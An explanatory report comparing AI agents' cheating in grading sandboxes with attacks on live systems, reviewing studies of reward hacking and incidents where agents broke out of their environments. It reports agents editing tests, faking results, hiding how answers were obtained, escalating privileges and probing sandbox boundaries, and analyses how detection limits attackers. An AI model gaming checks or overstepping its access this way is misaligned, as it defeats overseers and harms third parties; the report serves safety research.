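# Grading sandboxes and production systems as targets for exploitation by AI agents

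## What grading sandboxes and production systems are

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps by using tools, such as a command line or a web browser. Developers train and test agents in grading sandboxes, which are isolated computer environments where the agent does a task and is scored automatically. Agents often cheat in these sandboxes, sometimes in ways that look much like hacking. Companies also use agents on production systems, the live systems that people or organisations depend on, where a break-in would do real harm. The more alike the two kinds of target are, the more one can infer from the cheating about an agent's ability to break into live systems.

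### Training in a grading sandbox

The model at the centre of an agent only takes in text and returns text. Ordinary software called the agent scaffold turns it into an agent. As Gui (2026) describes in *Coding or Cheating?*, this software sends the model the task and a list of tools, runs the tool calls the model returns, adds the results to the record and sends the whole record back, repeating until the model replies without calling a tool. Engineers often call the scaffold a harness, but they also use that word for the system that sets and marks tasks. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the scaffold an "agent harness" and the marking system, which is part of the grading sandbox, an "evaluation harness".

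Agents learn in these sandboxes through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, describe the process. The model gets a task and a set of permitted actions, then makes an attempt. A grader, which is a program or a second model with a marking scheme, scores the attempt. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model attempts the same task many times because some algorithms learn by comparing attempts. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, these algorithms have nothing to compare, so several interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2 or 3% of the time.

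Many of these tasks come from coding. Gui explains that developers search public software projects for a reported bug and its fix, restore the code to its state just before the fix, and give the agent the bug report. The grader runs tests that fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code.

In an invented example, an agent is asked to fix a small program that counts the days between two dates but ignores leap years. For 1 February to 1 March 2024, it returns 28 instead of 29. Ten tests, two of which fail, are in a folder that the agent can edit because of an oversight. When the agent finishes, the grader runs whatever tests are in the folder and gives a score of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

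One agent reads the program, finds the line that gives every February 28 days, adds the leap-year rule and runs the tests. Another agent opens the two failing tests and changes their expected answers from 29 to 28, which is what the broken program returns. Both agents score 1, even though the second agent's program still has the bug.

The second agent's conduct is reward hacking, which means earning a good score by a route that the task's designers did not intend. It is also a harness exploit, because it takes advantage of a flaw in the grading sandbox. Reward hacking is the wider term, since an agent with permitted access to the web that copied the published repair would have hacked the reward without needing a flaw in the sandbox. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a research post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Hamin and Edelman call that kind of copying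 "solution contamination" and the exploitation of a gap in the scoring "grader gaming".

Developers know that agents can edit test files left in the sandbox. *Maco-RL* (2026), a method for training agents on mixed tasks, isolates the protected test files and restores them, so that an agent's edits cannot change its final score. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) goes further by putting the grader outside the sandbox, where it recomputes the right answers on data the agent never sees. But leaving test files within the agent's reach is an easy mistake to make, since an agent that repairs software has a legitimate use for tests. Thaman notes that SWE-bench, a well-known set of coding tasks, also does this.

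Gui notes that training reinforces a behaviour that satisfies the reward but violates its intent just as it would reinforce a real solution. Suppose that in eight attempts at the dates task, the model repairs the bug honestly once, edits the tests twice and fails five times. In a simple version of the comparison, the algorithm subtracts the average score, 3/8, from each result. The repair and the edits then count as +0.625 each, and each failure counts as −0.375. Because there are two edits, editing the tests gets twice as much total reinforcement as the honest repair. Scores can therefore rise while the model gets no better at the task, as the technical report on the model *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) warns. If the bug had been too hard to repair honestly and only one of the eight attempts had edited the tests, that edit would have counted as +0.875, and editing tests would have been the only behaviour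 reinforced. So broken or overly difficult tasks can teach the model only to cheat, provided that it finds the cheat at least once.

### A production system

A hypothetical company runs online appointment booking for dental practices. Patients, receptionists and the company's engineers all have accounts, as do some programs, such as the one that sends reminders. Each account has a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves an identity to a system and carries its permissions. Access controls determine what each identity may do. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving users and systems access only to what their job requires. At this company, the reminder program can read names and appointment times but not payment records, and a receptionist can see only one practice's data.

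An intruder who steals a receptionist's password therefore gains little access. To reach the full patient database, the intruder might seek higher permissions on a system already within reach, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA calls privilege escalation. The intruder might also try lateral movement, which means using access to one machine or account to reach others. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, notes that this often involves exploring the network to find the target and then passing through several systems and accounts to reach it. A stolen credential may be enough for each step. Otherwise, the intruder needs a software flaw, perhaps a published one that the company has neglected to fix. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, and the US standards institute NIST defines a zero-day attack as one that exploits such a flaw in hardware or software.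 Prompt updating doesn't protect against a zero-day, because no update exists to fix it.

The booking service logs logins and database queries, and an alert goes off if a receptionist's account requests ten thousand patient records at three in the morning. In its monitoring guidance, the NCSC treats logs as the minimum, since nobody can respond to an incident without them, and says that organisations under frequent attack may need a security operations centre to detect and respond to advanced attacks. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) lists incident handlers, engineers, lawyers and press officers among those who may take part in the response, along with leaders who may have the authority to shut down critical services. Responders can cancel the stolen password or disconnect a machine while the intruder is still active.

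The company can restore a deleted appointment book from its last backup, but only as it was when that backup was made. Backups cannot undo the theft of patient records or an appointment that a patient has already missed. NIST observes that recovery from incidents now often takes weeks or months. If an agent wrecks a disposable sandbox, the developer can delete it and start another.

### Three targets in one test

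An agent in a grading sandbox could attack three different things, so the earlier contrast between a toy sandbox and a guarded company is too simple. It is easy to lump the three together as "hacking the test".

One is the grader's rule, the condition the score depends on. In the dates task, the rule is that every test in the folder passes. The agent that changed 29 to 28 beat this rule using permissions it already had, without defeating any security control.

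Another is the sandbox software, which is the container or virtual machine that confines the agent, including its file permissions and limits on network access. Suppose the developer had locked the test folder, and the agent had exploited a flaw in the container to gain administrator rights and unlock it. The agent would still have scored 1, but the exploit would have required much more skill, and that skill would transfer more readily to production systems because companies also run their live services in containers and virtual machines.

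Both run on supporting infrastructure, which consists of real, shared services such as host machines, networks and package repositories (stores from which programs fetch ready-made software). OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 incident, in which its agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face, describes such an arrangement. Each training or test run had its own isolated container, but the containers could fetch software through an internal package repository, and many runs used the same credential for it. The repository was a real commercial product on OpenAI's network, with administrators and monitoring, and other jobs relied on it. Agents under test broke into the repository and used it to reach the internet.

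Supporting infrastructure is therefore already a production system in most respects, though its users are researchers rather than dental patients. Sandboxes and live systems differ only in degree, and an agent can reach something close to a live system while still inside the developer's own infrastructure.

Researchers draw similar distinctions but classify some cases differently. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes from AI research, separate systems that game a training signal from systems that break the intended constraints of their environment, which is roughly the distinction between the grader's rule and the sandbox software. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists exploiting tests and manipulating the execution environment as distinct mechanisms and warns against combining them into one rate. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026)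 places rewriting tests at the environment level, whereas Hamin and Edelman count an agent that disabled the checks inside its tests as grader gaming. For judging what an agent could do to a real company, the label matters less than which security control, if any, the agent had to defeat, and the dates task had none.

Security exercises need extra care because the intended solution is itself an attack. In a capture-the-flag task, the attacker proves success by retrieving a secret string, the flag. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sets agents such tasks with a defined scope and rules. An agent that gets the flag by exploiting the flaw planted for it has done what the designers asked. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts as cheating any action outside the scope or against the rules, such as attacking the machine that hosts the exercise. A cyber range is a larger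 exercise that uses a simulated network to practise or measure attacks of many steps. According to its account of one such exercise, AISI runs its ranges inside virtual machines to isolate the agents from its other infrastructure. Success within the rules is evidence that an agent can attack a simulated company, while cheating may be evidence that it can attack a real institute or only that it can search the web.

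### Capability, propensity and the question

An agent's capability is what it can do if it tries, and its propensity is what it tends to do. The edited tests in the dates task are evidence mainly of propensity, since any agent that can open a file and change a number has the capability. In another test, AISI had misconfigured a security task so that nobody could solve it, and the agent ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. It clearly showed propensity, but the agent wasn't capable enough to get past that particular defence. AISI believes the attempt could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

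The same model's propensity to attack can also vary greatly between settings. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during a security exercise, and found that the rate can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's production scaffold and instructions. Some of that drop may occur because the scaffold gives the model less to work with. Still, a low rate of attacks in one setting doesn't show that the model lacks the ability to attack in another.

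Success against grading sandboxes could overstate an agent's ability to break into production systems, because changing a number in an unguarded file takes none of the work needed to get past the dental company's defences. It could also understate that ability, because an agent that has found an easy way to get the score has no reason to look for a harder one. Whether it overstates or understates the ability may well differ between the three targets.

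It matters because people are reassured by good behaviour. Suppose the dental company lets an agent run its servers for a year, and the logs show no misuse. Let c be the chance that an agent inclined to misuse its position would have found an opening that year and taken it, leaving a trace. A trustworthy agent always produces a clean year, and an agent inclined to misuse produces one with probability 1 − c, so the clean record multiplies the odds that the agent is trustworthy by 1/(1 − c). The odds rise tenfold if c is 0.9, but only by about a ninth if c is 0.1. If the agent could not have broken through any of the company's controls, c is zero and the clean year is no evidence of trustworthiness. Even for a highly capable agent, c may be low, because the agent might hold back if it expected the staff to catch it.

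## Comparing the two attacks step by step

An agent's chance of finding an opening at the dental company would depend on how much of an intrusion it can carry out, and an intrusion involves several different kinds of work. Security specialists keep standard lists of them. Lockheed Martin's Cyberattack Chain has seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) builds its method on this chain. MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue is more detailed and groups techniques under 15 tactics, which are the attacker's reasons for acting, such as getting someone's password or keeping a foothold.

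Intruders repeat the tactics and use them out of order. They look around again after each move, and they may try several stolen passwords before one works. Still, a rough order makes it possible to check at which steps an agent meets the same problem in an ordinary grading sandbox, such as the one in the dates task.

| Stage | ATT&CK tactics | Against the dental company | Counterpart in a grading sandbox |
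|---|---|---|---|
| Learning what is there | Reconnaissance, Discovery | The intruder starts outside and has to work out which machines, accounts and programs exist | Partial: the agent explores too, but it starts inside, with most of what matters in view |
| Finding a flaw | Resource Development, Initial Access, Execution | The intruder looks for a weakness in software or settings, often without the source code, and prepares a way to use it | Full: the agent looks for a gap between what the designers meant and what the software enforces |
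| Gaining an identity | Credential Access | The intruder steals a password or key, or tricks someone into giving it up | Usually none: the agent already has the only account it needs |
| Widening access | Privilege Escalation | The intruder turns a receptionist's permissions into an administrator's | Partial: the agent needs this only if the developer has locked something |
| Lateral movement | Lateral Movement | The intruder passes from a reception computer through other machines to the patient database | None inside a single container |
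| Staying unnoticed | Stealth, Defense Impairment | The intruder avoids setting off alerts while staff watch the logs | Partial at best: some developers monitor runs, but the score rarely depends on it |
| Keeping access | Persistence, Command and Control | The intruder keeps a way back in after a restart or a change of password | None: the sandbox disappears when the attempt ends |
| Causing an effect | Collection, Exfiltration, Impact | The intruder copies, alters or destroys records that patients depend on | Partial: the effect is a false score, which the developer can throw away |

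ATT&CK has no separate tactic for finding a flaw. The nearest are the three that cover preparing an attack, getting in and running code.

Finding a flaw is the only stage with a full counterpart in both attacks, though the difficulty differs. In the dates task, the flaw was a folder that somebody forgot to lock. The dental company's engineers have presumably already looked for forgotten folders, and outside researchers may have spent years looking for flaws in the commercial software the company runs. An agent that spots the folder has shown that it can notice flaws, but not that it can find one where capable people have already searched.

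How the two attacks compare on staying unnoticed is more debatable. In April 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic was split into Stealth, which means passing for normal activity, and Defense Impairment, which means breaking the tools that defenders rely on. An agent that disables the checks inside its own tests is doing something like impairing a defence, so sandboxes offer some practice at that. They offer very little practice at passing for an ordinary user, such as a receptionist. AISI now monitors its test runs in real time, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), but staying unnoticed becomes part of the task only if the agent loses its score when it triggers an alert.

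A false score can also have lasting consequences, because training on it changes the model's weights. But developers normally save copies of a model during training, and can return to an earlier copy if they notice the false score in time.

### Skills that should carry over

Reading code is the most obvious step the two attacks share. The agent that edited the dates tests first had to work out what they checked, and an intruder who obtains a company's source code must do the same on a larger scale. AISI tried this on a staging copy of its own research platform (a duplicate where engineers try out changes before users see them). In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, the agents that only read source code produced the most warnings labelled "high" or "critical", but an experienced engineer judged many of them overstated or impossible to exploit, because some described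 choices AISI had made on purpose and others described holes that other code already closed.

Agents that could act on the running system gave more conclusive results, presumably because a wrong guess fails as soon as the agent tries it. Coding sandboxes also train agents to guess, test and guess again, since an agent repairing a bug runs the tests, reads the error and tries something else. Two OpenAI models worked this way when they took over Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security controls. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the network had no deliberately planted route in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them and combined what they learned from different systems.

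The agents also built or repaired their own tools. An agent can learn anywhere to use software in ways its makers didn't intend, and the habit works unchanged on a live network. In OpenAI's July incident, the agents used the package repository, which was meant to supply software, to reach the internet.

It is less clear that cheating teaches an agent to chain small flaws together. On AISI's platform, one model found a route of five independent steps from an ordinary researcher's account to other people's work and data, for less than £150 of model use. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but found it unintuitive and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Cheating on the dates task takes one step. An agent is more likely to learn to keep track of a long chain from honest work, such as a repair that touches twenty files. So a developer who removed every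 harness exploit would still be training this skill, and a low rate of cheating would be a poor guide to how skilled the agent was.

Sandboxes probably reward perseverance most of all. An agent loses only time when an attempt fails, so one that keeps trying does better than one that gives up. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model kept getting further through simulated attacks as AISI let it process more text, up to the limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). AISI's *Incident Report* partly attributes agents' unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in July 2026 to the same trait. The main agent kept looking for ways to achieve a difficult objective, and some of the ways it found led outside the exercise.

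### Steps that usually have no counterpart

There is nobody else in a grading sandbox, which accounts for most of what it lacks.

An intruder at the dental company has to take over someone else's account, which the agent in the dates task never needs to do. Tests designed to measure hacking often omit this step too. AISI started the agents on its research platform with an ordinary researcher's access, and it limited its conclusion about Mythos Preview to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered. Zero Energy came closer to requiring it, because the models began with a network connection but no account on the company's systems. But Help Net Security notes that a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

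Many organisations accept a change to their software only after a person has approved it. The closest equivalent in a sandbox is a grader that is itself a model, which an agent may be able to persuade. Such a grader usually sees only the submission and a marking scheme, whereas a human reviewer can ask who the contributor is, delay the decision for a week or stop replying. When one of AISI's agents submitted malicious code to a public project, a human maintainer refused it.

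Attackers also face consequences for their mistakes on live systems. If a clumsy attempt crashes the booking service, receptionists call the engineers, who start reading the logs, and the attacker can't undo the attempt. An agent that has only worked in disposable sandboxes has had no reason to learn which actions are safe to try, or to stop and think before trying an unsafe one.

The target may also change between attempts. In training, a model starts each attempt at a task from the same point, so whatever it discovers on one attempt stays true on the next. At the dental company, the staff's response to a failed attempt may leave the intruder's map of the network out of date. A conventional cyber range is fixed in the same way as the sandbox. Its state changes only in response to what the attacker does, as Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*.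 One remedy is to measure the attack, the repair and later attacks separately, as *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) does with software flaws whose solutions were not public.

Researchers have complained about such omissions for some time. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, wrote that capture-the-flag tasks have limited complexity and represent defensive monitoring poorly. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks with the tests developers were running. The tests concentrated on exploiting flaws and often neglected reconnaissance, evasion and keeping access. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) recommends benchmarks that cover the whole life of an attack and are updated regularly to keep pace with attackers.

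When a sandbox omits stages of an attack, the agent's ability at those stages goes unmeasured, so the results can understate what it can do as well as overstate it. Rodriguez and colleagues thought that models already showed significant potential at the stages that tests neglected, and they were writing in March 2025, about models far weaker than today's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a model can score too high because its training data included the test, but also that outsiders with better agent scaffolds have reportedly drawn more hacking ability from some models than testing before release had found. According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, OpenAI's models got as far as the production database when they broke into Hugging Face, and nobody could have predicted that from a count of edited test files.

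### Why detection matters

The lack of defenders to respond to the attack probably distorts the results more than any other omission. AISI acknowledges that its April tests did not penalize Mythos Preview for actions that would have set off security alerts. A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much such a penalty could matter, though nobody has measured these numbers for a real agent and a real company.

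Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p, that the tries are independent and that failure costs nothing. The agent fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, so it succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each try succeeds with probability p = 0.02 and the agent gets 200 tries, its chance of getting in at least once is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%.

Now suppose that defenders notice each failed try with probability d, and that they end the attack whenever they notice. Let S be the chance that the agent eventually succeeds, however many tries it wants. It succeeds at once with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d) it fails unnoticed, which puts it back where it started, with the same chance S as before. So

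S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S,

and solving for S gives

S = p/(p + d − pd).

With p still at 0.02 and d at 0.05, S is 0.02/0.069, or about 29%. The defenders miss 19 out of 20 failed tries but still stop the agent more often than not, because it typically needs dozens of tries and they can catch it on any that fail. On average, the attack ends in success or detection after 14 or 15 tries.

The agent's success depends on how p compares with d. The odds of success, S/(1 − S), are p/(d(1 − p)), or about p/d when p is small. Doubling d, the defenders' vigilance, therefore halves the agent's odds, and doubling p roughly restores them.

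| Chance of success per try | 200 tries, no penalty | d = 0.01 | d = 0.05 | d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.02 | 98% | 67% | 29% | 9% |
| p = 0.2 | almost 100% | 96% | 83% | 56% |

Where failure has no consequences, a tenfold improvement in the agent barely changes its success rate, because a rate of 98% leaves little room to improve. Against defenders with d at 0.05, the same improvement takes the agent from usually failing to usually succeeding. Two agents with nearly identical sandbox scores could therefore perform very differently at the dental company. AISI similarly concluded from its April results that environments without defences would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the most capable models.

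The gap widens when an intrusion has several stages. An attack with five independent stages succeeds about 0.2% of the time if each stage has a 29% chance of success, and more than 90% of the time if each has a 98% chance.

The value of d varies widely between defenders. During AISI's exercise on its own platform, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity, while a more advanced system detected some of it, including repeated attempts to take on credentials. For an organisation with only the basic system, d would have been close to zero and the no-penalty figure would have been more accurate. The advanced system responded to the same persistence that helps agents succeed in sandboxes. The value of d with a skilled security team on duty is still unknown. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no staff to respond. Infosecurity Magazine's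 *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh as saying that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team.

### Where the arithmetic could go wrong

Real tries are unlikely to be independent. Suppose that half of all companies have a flaw that the agent finds with probability 0.04 per try, and the other half have no flaw within its reach. The average chance of success on a first try is still 0.02. But 200 tries without penalty succeed at only about 50% of companies, because no number of tries works at the rest. With d at 0.05, the agent succeeds at about 23%. Detection therefore cuts the agent's success by a little over half, rather than the 70% calculated for independent tries. Assuming independence overstates the benefit of monitoring because it overestimates how often repeated tries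 succeed without penalty.

Learning has the opposite effect. If the agent learned enough from each failure to raise its chance of success on the next attempt by 0.02 (0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and so on), it would succeed about 70% of the time against the same defenders, up from 29%. This steady rise is hypothetical, but the models that solved Zero Energy did use what they learned on one system against another.

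Agents may also learn from each other. In AISI's July incident, later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left in public. Using several agents helps an attacker even if they share nothing. If defenders have to stop five agents separately, and each has a 29% chance of getting in, at least one succeeds about 82% of the time. If the agents take turns and the first alert leads the staff to shut out all five, the group does no better than a single agent. The attacker's advantage therefore depends heavily on whether the person reading the alert recognizes the start of a campaign or sees only one odd login.

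An attacker may also be able to make most of its failed attempts outside the target system. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an intruder who had about a dozen agents rehearse against commercial security products on separate virtual machines and later used the results in a real attack. Rehearsing on a copy raises p for the real attempt, provided that the copy is close enough to the target. Detection is therefore less reassuring against an attacker who can buy the same products as the defender. Rehearsal helps less where the defences depend on the habits of one company's staff, which are harder to copy.

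Finally, detecting an attack doesn't always end it. If detection ends the attack only half the time, the effective value of d drops from 0.05 to 0.025 and the agent's chance of success rises from 29% to about 45%. The agent that submitted malicious code to the public project carried on after somebody challenged it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, most of whom work for the security company Alias Robotics, ran an attacking agent on the same simulated networks with and without AI defenders. On a military network, the attacker took over all 16 machines when unopposed and none when it faced a defender, but the defenders could also close holes in advance, so the difference can't all be attributed to detection. On a company network, a defender running on Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the number of machines lost by 45%. A smaller model noticed the attacker ten times as fast, but it failed to replace the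 compromised credentials and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

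## Evidence from cheating in grading sandboxes

Most of the cheating researchers have recorded in grading sandboxes would be of little use against the dental company. Agents usually satisfy a visible check without doing the work, or find an answer that somebody left accessible. Less often, they have attacked the machine running the task, and some of those attacks used the same kinds of methods as a real intrusion.

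### Satisfying a visible check

In a typical example from the Reward Hacking Benchmark, Thaman's set of long data and programming jobs, an agent running on DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a small prediction model on it and report the model's accuracy. A checking program in the sandbox confirmed that the report contained the right kinds of numbers and that a model file existed. The agent read the checking program and worked out that it never opened the model file. The agent then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty model file. The submission passed, and Thaman caught the agent only by recomputing the figures on hidden data. As in the dates task, the agent had no security control to get past.

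In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three models to look for ways to pass command-line tasks without solving them as intended, and gathered 3,632 successful exploits from 331 tasks. In 2,243 of the exploits (62%), the agent's work passed the tests but contained no real logic. The agent replaced or altered system software in only 428 (12%). Intruders may alter system software too, but they have to gain control of the computer first.

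Very small models can learn the simplest of these exploits. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* describes a coding environment in which Qwen3-4B, which has about four billion weights, learned to overwrite the tests used to score it.

Some exploits of visible checks do take expertise. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language whose software checks proofs mechanically. The agent's submission switched off part of that checking. The grader ran in a separate environment that the agent couldn't touch, but it rebuilt the project exactly as submitted and gave full marks to an invalid proof. The agent broke no access rule, because it acted only through its submission, which the grader was supposed to accept. Many attacks on live systems also work through input that the system is supposed to accept. The dental company's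 website, for example, has to accept files from patients, and an intruder may be able to upload one that changes how the company's software behaves.

### Finding leaked answers

When OpenAI reviewed its training runs after the July incident, it found that the vast majority of cheating involved finding answers on public websites or in version history, the stored record of changes to a program's code. Looking up an answer usually saves the agent a lot of work. In one of Thaman's tasks, an agent had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain entries, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 used two tool calls to list the folder, find an index meant for the grader and copy the answer from it.

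In November 2026, Gui tested whether models would look for leaked answers when there were none to find. Each model made three attempts at each of 20 hard tasks from three large software projects, including Linux. Gui blocked the network, removed every later version of the code and let the agents read files but not change them. Nearly every model still searched for the published fix. The agents typically began with an honest attempt and turned to the version history when they got stuck. If that failed, some searched the raw storage underlying the history, and some went on to search the whole disk for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. A few of their commands examined the sandbox's own boundary, but no agent got past it.

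Gui regards this as a shortcut the models learned in training environments that leaked answers, not as a sign of intelligence. Developers' accounts of training make that plausible. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that agents in training took the reference code directly until the developers hid the version history and disabled the commands for reading it. *MiMo-V2.6* reports so much trouble with leaks that its developers built a separate agent to find them, and repeated the clean-up until it could find no more. But Gui tested finished models, so the experiment can't show where they learned to do this. A human engineer looking for lost code would also use many of the same commands.

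The habit of searching for leaked answers would be useful to an intruder who already has some access to a system. Gui points out that on a developer's own computer, the same search would reach personal files, other projects and credentials. At the dental company, it might turn up a database password in a forgotten file. Searching for leaked answers therefore resembles an intrusion more closely than editing a test does, although it may take no more skill.

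### Attacking the machine underneath

OpenAI describes two cases from training in which agents went further. In one, the agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs with those of its own version. The agent found a flaw in the set-up that let it write files into the environment holding the original. This gave it access to the original code, which it copied exactly into its submission.

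In the other case, the agent had to publish a post on a social media site inside the sandbox and make the post show a particular update time, which the site offered no way to set. The agent explored its environment widely and found that its browser ran with root privileges (full administrator rights over a machine). It used the browser to give itself the same privileges and then changed the time directly.

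Both agents used recognisable intrusion skills. The agent that copied the library got from one environment into another, which is close to lateral movement. The agent that changed the time escalated its privileges. OpenAI had made this much easier by running a browser with far more privileges than it needed, but companies make that mistake too. OpenAI doesn't mention a stolen credential or a defender trying to stop the agent in either case.

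Both agents received a reward, so training made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure became more frequent during one training run, which contributed to the model that drove most of the July attack on Hugging Face. Agents were especially likely to probe when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken, which happens often in a large training run. OpenAI also found that agents sometimes tried to hide from automated graders how they had obtained an answer.

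The rising rate is good evidence that the agents became more inclined to probe, but weaker evidence that they became better at it, because an agent that makes more attempts will succeed more times even if its skill hasn't improved.

Other researchers have seen agents attack the grader's environment. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of repair tasks, reports that in an early version of one task an agent exploited a flaw to run its own code where the grader ran. Zheng and colleagues noticed a recurring pattern in which the grader executed code inside the agent's file when loading it. Security engineers have long warned about this class of flaw, which also occurs in production software.

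Such attacks make up a small share of the total. Zheng and colleagues examined 419 exploits from 178 tasks and identified which standard defences would have prevented each one. Tighter limits on a container's access to its host machine would have blocked the exploits in only two tasks, both of which involved escapes through the software that controls the container. Moving the grader into a separate environment would have blocked most of the exploits that relied on hidden files, trusted files or a false score. The sample isn't representative of ordinary runs because it includes some in which researchers had prompted the agent to cheat. But such prompting should make sophisticated attacks more common, so their rarity suggests that the agents either found them difficult or, more likely in many of these tasks, had an easier route.

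### When agents cheat

Thaman measured how often 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek cheat without being asked to. The four families of tasks cover data processing, log analysis, speeding up programs and rebuilding datasets from fragments. Each family has six steps, which agents did separately or in chains. Thaman left checking programs and other helpful files near the agent's work, as is common practice, but planted no extra weaknesses. Software classified each run from a log of the agent's commands and file changes. A run could count as an exploit even if the final answer was right.

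The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Because the sample was small, the true rate for the two Claude models could have been as high as 1.3%.

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training, but V3 then learned mainly from examples of good answers, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. V3 cheated in only 0.6% of runs, and R1-Zero cheated much more in all four families of task. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages cheating but doesn't prove it, because the two models' later training differed in other ways too. Cheating rates among OpenAI's models followed a similar pattern, rising from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3, which relies much more on reinforcement learning. But o3 is also more capable, which could itself lead to more exploits.

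Models also cheated more when honest work became harder. Thaman made a second version of each task with more data and tighter limits but the same shortcuts. An honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, and exploit rates rose for all 13 models. R1-Zero's rose to 22.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's to 1.8%, although Sonnet's increase on its own could be due to chance. In chains of tasks, rates jumped at the fifth step, the first one the grader marks on data the agent can't see. Thaman attributes this to shortcuts becoming more attractive when agents can no longer check their own work.

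Researchers may not notice every exploit of a natural weakness. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoided this problem by planting shortcuts in 21 text games, such as Wordle and Battleship, so that software could record every use. In single-player games, the shortcut was either a bug in the game's code or a file containing the answer. In two-player games, one file revealed the opponent's private instructions and another let the model insert text into what the opponent saw. Each of 12 models played five series of three games in each environment.

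On average, the models exploited the bug in 35% of series, read the opponent's instructions in 18%, opened the answer file in 13% and tampered with the opponent's text in 4%. A model's rate for one shortcut did not reliably predict its rate for another. GPT-5.4 never opened an answer file but exploited bugs in 28% of series. GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60% of series but tampered with the opponent's text in fewer than 6%.

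These differences partly reflect how easy each shortcut was to find. In a separate experiment with Wordle, Roth and colleagues varied where they put the answer, from a place named in the model's instructions to an encrypted file in a crowded set of folders. Cheating fell as the answer became harder to reach. Two models, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, took the answer every time when they knew where it was and never when they had to look for it. Some models also found a bug but failed to use it to win.

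When a shortcut is easy, a high rate of cheating mostly measures agents' willingness to cheat. The timing of exploits supports this. When Roth and two colleagues later planted answers in a folder among the agent's files, half of the first uses came in the first quarter of the run. In the collection Zheng and colleagues studied, where most weaknesses were accidental, the typical first attempt came 60% of the way through the run. Agents probably needed that time to get stuck on the honest approach and find a weakness to exploit.

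### Whether learned exploits carry over

Training can make an agent repeat one exploit without making it better at finding others. To tell whether an agent is repeating a known exploit or has become better at finding new ones, the research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable grader, which it describes in *Investigating reward hacking*. Some exploits were trivial, such as adding a particular comment to the code, and others were hard for the best open models of the time. Each problem contained a hint from which the model could in principle work out the exploit.

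EleutherAI first tried reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models, which learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the instructions asked them to look for exploits. The researchers then trained several models directly on 371 examples covering 13 of 26 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13.

When asked to look for exploits, both Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, found about 35% of those they had not seen in training. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases and Qwen fewer than 5%. The two models were roughly equally able to find new exploits, but the tendency to use them carried over in GPT-OSS and hardly at all in Qwen. Training mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked, with a few exceptions, including one kind of exploit that both models managed only after training.

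This suggests that learning to cheat changes propensity more than capability. It is limited evidence about today's agents because the models were small and the exploits were tricks in submitted code, which did not require exploring a network or taking over a machine.

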